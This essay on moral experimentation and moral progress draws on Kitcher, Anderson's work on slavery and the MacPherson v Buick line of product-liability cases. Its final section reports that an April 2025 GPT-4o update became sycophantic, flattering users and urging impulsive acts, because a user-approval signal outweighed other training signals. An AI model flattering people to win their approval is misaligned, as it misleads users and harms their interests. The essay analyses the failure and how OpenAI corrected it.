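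Asking permission can remove much of the wrong. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher was open to using social experiments in moral inquiry if all the participants gave informed consent. The woman with the loan fund could tell rejected applicants that she is choosing a few of them by lot, and that most such loans turn out badly. Some would then decline, and those who accepted might be better risks than the rest, so she would learn less about the whole group. Consent can also change what the experimenter is testing. If Alice has agreed to hear honest opinions, an honest opinion will probably hurt her less, and you will learn little about telling the truth to people who haven't agreed. And consent means little if the borrower is about to lose his home and can't get money anywhere else.

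Popper and Hänni argue that society should encourage moral experiments because they are a public good. Anyone can learn from an experiment without leaving less for others, and it is hard to stop others from benefiting. People usually supply too little of such goods because they bear the burden and receive only a small part of the benefit. Popper and Hänni therefore want people to be more forgiving of their friends' moral mistakes, and courts to be more lenient to young offenders and to pioneers in new fields such as gene editing and artificial intelligence. They would also delay legislation on such fields, although they think gaining moral information would not justify raising the risk of human extinction.

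But leniency, unlike a subsidy for a public park, doesn't spread the cost among taxpayers. When a court is lenient with a reckless doctor because his mistake taught everyone something, it helps the doctor but not the patient he injured. If the public benefits from the lesson, that is at least as strong a reason to compensate the patient out of public funds as it is to spare the doctor.

### The evidence of people who ran away

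In the dress example, the experimenter judges the trial's success by their own feelings. That may do little harm between friends, but many people have a strong interest in feeling comfortable about how they treat others. Elizabeth Anderson, who had earlier interpreted Mill's breakdown as a test of Bentham's ideas, studied this problem in the history of slavery.

Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, argues that the usual methods of moral philosophy did little to overcome the bias of people who defended American slavery. The Golden Rule tells people to treat others as they would want to be treated. A slaveholder could accept this and still say that if he were a slave, he would want a kind master. The same bias affected people who took morality seriously. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes the slave trader John Newton, who was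 deeply religious but had no scruples about his work. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge the trade.

Slaveholders also made claims that anyone could check. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson says they wrote volumes arguing that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North, because an owner did not turn his slaves out when the price of cotton fell. She answers that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south in any numbers to become slaves. This resembles the comparison between people who move to farms and people who move to cities, except that nearly everyone moved in one direction, and at great risk.

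The escapes are good evidence partly because they do not depend on an abolitionist's standards. By arguing that slaves were happy, the slaveholders had admitted that the slaves' happiness mattered, so their defence failed by their own standard. Yet the escapes persuaded few slaveholders, because an owner could always blame ingratitude or troublemakers from the North.

Anderson attributes this to the owners' power. People who can impose rules on others tend to make rules that suit themselves, and they can ignore complaints without losing anything. She finds a similar bias in some opponents of slavery. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet thought women should have equal rights immediately, but his plan for ending slavery would have made most slaves wait decades for their freedom, partly so that owners would not lose their fortunes. He may have thought owners would accept nothing faster,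 as many reformers in Latin America did. Even so, he was asking slaves to give up years of freedom to win their owners' cooperation, and he asked nothing similar of women.

In drug trials, patients and researchers are often not told who is taking the drug, because hope can affect what they report. Anderson thinks moral inquiry also needs ways of correcting for bias. These would not guarantee true conclusions, but they would give people more reason to trust the conclusions. Her main proposal is that the people whom a rule burdens must be able to hold the powerful accountable for it. She calls this contention, which in *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (Anderson, 2013) includes litigation, protest and revolution as well as argument. Slaves, for example, left plantations without passes, broke tools, and roasted their owners' pigs, while abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted sugar.

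Contention forces people to pay attention, and Anderson also treats it as evidence. She thinks right and wrong depend on principles that everyone could accept together, and each act of resistance showed that somebody did not accept slavery. But slaveholders resisted too, which is also a problem for Railton's evidence from social unrest, so Anderson needs some way to weigh one refusal against another. Counting protesters won't provide it, but she could draw a convincing distinction between the slave, who was refusing to let someone else control his life, and the owner, who was refusing to give up control of other people's lives.

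The years after emancipation provide better evidence. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) treats them as experiments in what free labour would mean in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. Defenders of slavery had often claimed that black people would not work unless forced. While slavery lasted, this claim could easily remain a hidden false negative, because owners never tried the alternative. After emancipation, freed people fought over the terms of their work. Anderson argues that in all three places they won more freedom than the arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them, and partly corrected racist beliefs about black people.

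So freed people not only supplied data for somebody else's experiment but also helped decide what would count as success. They were unusually well placed to do so, because Mill wanted judges who had tried both ways of living. Freed people had been slaves and then free workers, while hardly any of their former owners had been either.

### Kitcher's inclusive conversation

Kitcher (2012) describes ethics as something human beings have worked out together for most of their history, by experimenting with different ways of living with one another. According to LMU Munich's *The Munich Lectures in Ethics 2019* (2019), he denies that moral truths already exist for people to discover. He measures progress by the problems people have overcome, not by how close they are to a final goal. Doctors can likewise make progress by curing diseases without agreeing on what perfect health would be. On this view,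 moral truths are the parts of a moral tradition that remain stable as people go on using it to solve problems.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a problem and what counts as a solution. Kellogg (2022) lists Kitcher's principles in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, a review of the book based on these lectures. People have a possible moral problem whenever someone resents that accepted morality permits a situation. If the problem is urgent, they should ask what an ideal conversation about it would conclude. Such a conversation includes the perspectives of everyone with a stake, uses the best available information, and requires the participants to engage with one another. A change counts as progress if people would keep it through an endless series of such conversations.

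The manager could apply Kitcher's principles to the double shifts. Her team had voted for the shifts, but the night cleaners had no vote, and for a month they had to work around people who were still at their desks at midnight. Nobody asked the team's families either, though the children would see little of their parents. She would have to consider all of these people before she could call the vote a decision by everyone it affected.

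She will probably never have an ideal conversation, though, and may imagine one in which everybody agrees with her. A real complaint from the cleaners is harder to mistake for agreement. Anderson's emphasis on contention is therefore a useful addition to Kitcher's method.

Neither approach deals easily with people who don't complain. Kitcher knows that people can adapt to restrictions, so he wants societies to periodically review which ways of living they consider suitable for which groups, even if nobody has objected. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) argues that he is not entitled to this requirement if progress consists only in following his procedure, because the procedure starts from somebody's complaint and has nothing to solve without one. According to the paper, Kitcher must either drop the requirement or appeal to some standard outside the procedure.

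Kitcher could answer that women and others have often come to resent restrictions once they learned of alternatives, so past experience gives people a reason not to rely on the absence of complaints. This is a fair inductive argument, but it assumes that the later resentment is a better guide than the earlier contentment. In many cases it may be, because the resentful are better informed. That reason does not apply when the contented and the resentful knew the same facts and had merely grown up wanting different things.

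Some of those affected can't complain. Kitcher told Justice Everywhere that conversations about global warming should include the perspectives of future generations, which the participants would have to imagine. Those generations can't correct a spokesman who gets their interests wrong. Small children and animals can't organise mass resistance either, yet many countries have laws that protect them. So mass resistance by the victims can't be the only way people come to treat others better.

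### Learning or a shift of power

Anderson (2013) asks how anyone can know that the world learned something from abolition without assuming that present beliefs are correct. A sceptic would say nobody can, because one group defeated another and the winners' descendants call the victory progress.

The history gives the sceptic plenty of evidence. Anthis and Anthis (2017), in *Social Movement Lessons from the British Antislavery Movement*, quote the historian Robert Fogel's remark that slavery "stood above criticism for 3,000 years". If experience shows that slavery is wrong, it seems to have taken a very long time, and in the United States a war settled the matter. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown attributes the start of the British campaign against the slave trade in the late 1780s to the American Revolution and its aftermath, not to any new discovery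 about slaves. An article from the Open University argues that British abolition came from above and was not driven by the voices of former slaves, which counts against applying Anderson's account to Britain.

Some of Kitcher's readers make the same point about moral progress in general. Kellogg quotes a commentator who calls much of that progress "a history of power" rather than of conversation. Kellogg thinks both descriptions leave out how conflict changes people's habits and preferences. American suffragists had to fight for the vote because nobody invited them to discuss it. But women also undercut the claim that they were too fragile for public life when they went out to work in large numbers at the end of the First World War. Kitcher accepts that past progress was mostly blind and lucky, and could easily have gone the other way.

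This is strong evidence against the idea that slavery ended because its defenders changed their minds. People may still have learned something, because what causes a change can differ from what justifies it. Suppose nurses report that a surgeon's patients keep getting infections because he doesn't wash his hands, and the hospital ignores them until they go on strike. The strike explains why the hospital changed its rules, but the infections are why the new rules are better. Surgeons can also strike, and for worse causes, so we have to check the reports to find out who is right.

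Some of the reports about slavery are true regardless of who won the war. Slaves were not content, and freed people worked without owners. Slaves had also been running away throughout the 3,000 years, so the evidence was already there, but the people with the power to end slavery did not treat it as evidence. On this reading, the shift of power was part of how societies learned, because once former slaves could testify, petition and bargain, their societies could use facts they had previously ignored.

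The sceptic has a stronger case about individual slaveholders. Some probably wrote about happy slaves only to impress readers in the North, and cared about their slaves' happiness only so far as it affected the harvest. Such a man lost his power, but no argument he had relied on was refuted. His grandchildren may have sincerely condemned slavery, but they were raised to, so their agreement adds little to what the freed people had already said.

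People who are sure they have learned a moral lesson can also stop listening to others. Fuerstein, in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, points out that people have often used talk of progress to disparage and coerce societies they considered backward. Colonial officials who believed they were bringing progress seldom asked the people they governed whether life was getting better, and they could punish anyone who told them it wasn't.

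## Revising written standards: law and the specifications of AI systems

A court, unlike a colonial official, has to hear people who claim that its rules have failed them, and it usually has to answer them in writing. But judges can't change a rule as easily as the manager, who could stop deferring to her staff overnight without telling anyone. Many judges apply the same legal rule, including some who dislike it, and thousands of people who never go to court plan their affairs around it. A much-discussed example is the rule about who may sue over a defective product, which *Reason and Precedent in the Law* calls a classic specimen of legal reasoning.

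### From the mail coach to the motor car

In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English mail-coach driver was hurt when his coach broke down because of hidden defects. He sued the man who had agreed with the Postmaster-General to supply the coach, but lost in the Court of Exchequer because he had no contract with the supplier himself. Lord Abinger, the senior judge, feared that if the driver could sue, every passenger and passer-by could too, with "the most absurd and outrageous consequences".

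New York's highest court made an exception ten years later in *Thomas v Winchester*, which Cardozo (1916), in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, calls a landmark. A dealer had sold a druggist belladonna, a deadly poison, labelled as extract of dandelion. The druggist used it in good faith to fill a prescription, and it poisoned the patient. The court let the patient recover damages from the dealer because mislabelled poison puts lives in imminent danger. It kept the old rule for ordinary goods, so a careless wagon maker would still owe nothing to someone who hired the wagon and was hurt when it overturned.

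Later judges had to decide which goods were dangerous enough for the exception. They refused claims over a saw's balance wheel that broke after five years and a steam boiler that exploded. They allowed claims over a ninety-foot painters' scaffold, bottles of fizzy water and a coffee urn.

Donald MacPherson's Buick collapsed and threw him out because the spokes of one wheel were made of bad wood. The company had bought the wheel from another firm and had not inspected it properly. It argued that it owed a duty only to the dealer who had bought the car from it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that the dealer was the one person who almost certainly would not use the car. He held that a manufacturer must make a product carefully if the product is reasonably certain to endanger people when badly made, and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it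 again.

The American legal scholar Edward Levi used these cases in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949) to argue that legal rules change as judges apply them. Judges first create a category, such as dangerous things, to explain why one case resembles another. They can sort new cases by that category for a time, but eventually the decisions stop fitting it and judges restate the rule. For example, once a coffee urn counted as dangerous and a steam boiler did not, it was hard to explain why a car should be left out of the dangerous category.

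The old rule was a test of who deserved compensation, and it had false negatives, injured people whose good claims it rejected. The woman with the loan fund never found out about her false negatives, because she had no further contact with the applicants she refused. A court does hear from people its rule turns away, because their lawyers argue that the rule should not exclude them. But it doesn't hear from those who never sue because their lawyers tell them the rule makes it pointless.

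### Did the judges discover anything?

Cardozo said that precedents from the days of stagecoaches did not fit modern travel, and that the principle had stayed the same while the things it covered had changed. Chief Judge Willard Bartlett disagreed. MacPherson's car had been going at eight miles an hour, and Bartlett thought a bad wheel was no more dangerous on a car than on a horse-drawn carriage at that speed. Yet the courts had never let someone who was not a party to the sale sue the maker of an ordinary carriage. Bartlett thought the majority was changing the law, which was the legislature's job.

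Bartlett was right that the rule had changed. Cars built to go fifty miles an hour made the problem worse, but anyone in 1842 could have foreseen that a badly maintained coach might injure its driver. If Cardozo's reasoning was sound, courts had been rejecting valid claims long before there were cars. But the judges who decided *Thomas v Winchester* had already accepted that people should not carelessly endanger strangers. The court in 1916 extended that standard and did not need a new ultimate one.

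Lord Abinger's fear was partly a prediction that judges could have checked. By 1916, New York courts had for more than sixty years allowed some strangers to a contract to sue. Those cases offered some evidence about whether the consequences were outrageous, but neither Cardozo nor Bartlett examined it.

Cardozo (1921), in *The Nature of the Judicial Process*, described judging as a kind of experiment. He quoted the legal scholar Munroe Smith, who said that judges treat rules as "working hypotheses" and test them again in every new case. If a rule gives a result that feels unjust, judges reconsider the rule. If it keeps producing unjust results, they eventually reformulate it, and if the rules that follow from a principle keep failing, they re-examine the principle.

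Cardozo's example was the principle that a man may run his business as he pleases, even if his purpose is to make someone else lose money. He thought most judges would have accepted this fifty years earlier, with exceptions such as nuisances. But as disputes multiplied, the results began to look wrong. By 1921 the exception had become the rule, and most judges were inclined to say that nobody may set out to injure another person in business without a just excuse.

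This resembles Dewey's method, and Cardozo often quoted Dewey. It also has the same weakness, since it depends on somebody feeling that a result is unjust. Cardozo expected judges to follow the customary morality of their time. He admitted that they might interpret it no better than anyone else, but said that someone had to have the power to interpret it. This kind of testing can bring the law closer to what a society already believes. It helps much less when the society is wrong, particularly if the people with power have reasons not to notice, as many slaveholders did.

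Cardozo also wrote that judging at its highest is "not discovery, but creation". Judges who create a new rule have still learned where the old one failed. The injuries to customers were good evidence that the old rule left out people it should have protected, but much weaker evidence about what should replace it. The court could have made manufacturers pay for every injury from a defective product, even when they had not been careless, or made an exception only for cars. Cardozo left open whether the firm that made the wheel could be liable too.

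### The cost of changing a public rule

If judges changed a rule whenever a result felt wrong, nobody could rely on it. Cardozo describes a French court that came close to doing this between 1889 and 1904. Its judges seem to have asked in each case what a good man would want to do, sometimes despite a contrary statute. Cardozo objected that a judge who looked only at the person in front of him might release anyone from a contract that had become a burden, although everyone benefits from being able to rely on contracts.

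Cardozo's own court had another reason for caution. Only seven of its ten judges sat at a time, so a close case might go one way this week and the other way next week. If six of the ten favour a rule, four oppose it, and the seven are chosen at random, the opponents have a majority only when all four sit, which happens on 20 of the 120 possible panels. If judges ignored earlier decisions, the court would reject its own majority's rule one time in six. With the ten judges evenly divided, it would reject the rule half the time. He concluded that judges must often stand by decisions they think their colleagues got wrong the week before.

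Changing a rule can also be unfair to people who relied on it. Courts usually apply a new rule to the case in which they adopt it, so when MacPherson won, Buick had to pay for something it had done under the old rule. According to Bartlett's dissent in *MacPherson*, Buick had bought 80,000 wheels from the same reputable firm, and before the accident none had proved to be made of defective wood.

Cardozo later used a defective car wheel to argue that such unfairness is rare. No manufacturer, he argued, skips inspecting its wheels on the ground that only the dealer can sue. It already owes the dealer a duty to inspect them, so failing to do so is already wrong, and the court decides only how much the manufacturer must pay. This is a good answer to a firm that was merely careless. But a firm can rely on the rule that only dealers can sue without ever deciding to be careless. If it expects claims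 only from dealers, who rarely drive the cars, it may buy less insurance, set lower prices and spend less on inspection.

Cardozo also describes a car manufacturer that lost at trial but won on appeal, where the court held that it owed no duty to the injured man. The trial judge followed that ruling and dismissed the claim. By the time the case returned to the same appeal court, the New York courts had decided *MacPherson*. The appeal court followed *MacPherson* and reversed the dismissal, so the manufacturer lost on the same evidence it had won on before.

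Courts sometimes protect people from such reversals. If a state's highest court declares a statute void and later upholds it, most courts do not apply the statute to transactions made in between. Cardozo thought judges should be more willing to abandon a bad rule when it probably had not affected what the parties did.

### Rules for a changing activity

The cases about defective goods took more than seventy years to reach Buick, partly because judges had to wait for people to sue. Financial regulators can rewrite their rules without waiting for a lawsuit. In *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, Millgram says people want new financial regulations after every crash, because the industry has changed and they have noticed a new problem. He thinks of morality as rules of the road for a society. As people specialise in new kinds of work, they deal with one another in new ways, and the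 old rules may no longer be suitable.

The comparison is useful because it shows that a rule may need replacing even if it was never a mistake. A limit on borrowing may have worked well until banks invented a way round it. But the comparison can also make a mistake look like an outdated rule. The mail-coach driver was badly hurt before cars were invented, so the rule in his case may have been wrong from the start. When someone says a standard was right for its time, we should ask whether the people it harmed would have agreed.

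Millgram adds that people must be able to apply the rules they have to follow. He admires Aristotle but would not tell everyone to do what a wise person would do, because most people could not work out what that was. This limits how far a public standard can follow its author's best judgment. A tax inspector's judgment might suit each family's circumstances better than any tax code, but families need to know in advance what they will owe.

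### When users approved of flattery

AI companies have also started to write down how their systems should behave. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, does this in its Model Spec. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version went too far to please people, flattering them but also confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

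OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. This method is related to, but more elaborate than, the reward-learning rule that Cushman applied to morality. The scores combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it fits the Model Spec and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

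Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If users' approval counts for 30 per cent of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.1 to 6.2. If it counts for 50 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5, even though nobody has decided that flattery is good.

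Flattering answers were false positives because the approval signal rewarded them even though they were bad for the people who received them. The woman with the loan fund noticed her false positives when borrowers stopped paying, but a man who asks whether to leave his job and is told that he is brave and brilliant has no reason to press the thumbs-down button that day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces a passage in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

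Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the update generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also seemed to go well, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users and later called this the wrong decision. The trial measured things like thumbs-up ratings and which answers people preferred, so it was close to judging the model by the same approval signal used to train it. The experts were judging by something else, so their unease was better evidence than it seemed.

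The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to stop a release even if users in a trial liked the model.

These were corrections to how OpenAI measured good behaviour. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI could recognise the failure by its own written standard, as the head teacher could recognise that his punishments had failed when they made the children spiteful. If the Model Spec had made pleasing users the model's highest priority, OpenAI might have seen the same evidence as success.

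### Revising the document itself

Anthropic, a rival company, has revised its written standard more fundamentally. It published a "constitution" for its Claude models in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that one of the main problems with the old guidelines was that Claude struggled to apply them to new situations. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as a move away from a simple list. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) reports that the new document is 84 pages long and explains the reasons for its values.

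Anthropic was therefore moving towards the kind of standard that Millgram thought unsuitable for the public. The two positions are compatible, because Claude is the document's main audience and may be able to use guidance that most people could not. But other people need to judge whether the model has followed that guidance. An outsider can easily check whether a model broke a rule against naming private individuals, but will find it much harder to check whether it showed good judgment.

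Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude’s Constitution with sharper focus on ethics and safety* reports that Anthropic calls the constitution a "living document". Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) that they expect parts of it to look mistaken later and intend to revise it. OpenAI has published several versions of its Model Spec. Both companies can revise their documents without waiting for a complaint, hearing an opponent or publishing the views of colleagues who disagree. This makes it easier to correct a mistake, but also easier to drop a good provision because it has become inconvenient.

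A mistake in a widely used model also spreads faster than a court's mistake. A year before New York changed its rule in 1916, a federal appeals court had decided the opposite in another car case, so lawyers could compare the two. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and acknowledged that a single default could not capture every preference. The company has since planned to try some updates first with volunteers. They would have agreed to the risk, but people who enjoy testing new models may react differently from everyone else.

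### Whose reactions count

A thumbs-down comes from the person using the chatbot, who knows best whether an answer solved her problem, but the answer may also affect other people. If a chatbot encourages an angry man to leave his wife, the wife can't rate the answer. She is in the same position as MacPherson under the old rule, which recognised a duty to the buyer but not to the person in the car, though MacPherson could at least ask a court to change the rule. A company that wants to hear from people like the wife has to look for them.

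Developers and expert testers may notice what users miss, but they have a different bias. OpenAI says its testers are experienced designers who have internalised the Model Spec, so they should be good at recognising when a model departs from it and worse at recognising when the Spec itself is wrong. OpenAI also trains its models on ideal answers written by people or by existing models, so the writers' opinions about a good answer become part of the standard before any user reacts. If the writers all think a good answer is long and polite, the model will start out giving such answers even to users who prefer blunt ones.

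Companies can also ask the models for their views. Askell and colleagues list several Claude models among the constitution's authors, and say that the document directly shapes Claude's behavior. Claude's approval of the constitution is therefore weak evidence that it is good, much as the New Lanark children's agreement was weak evidence for Owen's principles.

A model's objections to the document that shaped it can be better evidence about the document's provisions than its approval. Suppose the model approves of 95 per cent of the good provisions and 90 per cent of the bad ones. A developer learns almost nothing from its approval, because it approves of good and bad provisions nearly equally often. But the model objects to 10 per cent of the bad provisions and only 5 per cent of the good ones, so an objection doubles the odds that a provision is bad. An objection is weaker evidence if the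 developer has trained the model to find objections, since the model may then object to good provisions just as often.

A model can also provide evidence without giving an opinion. If two provisions require opposite answers to the same question, the model's erratic answers may reveal a conflict that the writers overlooked. Similarly, Claude's difficulty with new situations was evidence against the 2023 document, and Anthropic could notice it without asking for Claude's opinion.

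To find out whether a model's objection to a standard comes from its training on that standard, a company could train one model on the old version and another on the new, then have each assess both. If each model rates its own version higher, the company has mainly measured the effect of training. If both criticise the same provision, neither version alone is likely to explain the criticism. But two models trained mostly on the same text could share a mistake that came from neither version, so the company would still need to ask the people affected by the results.
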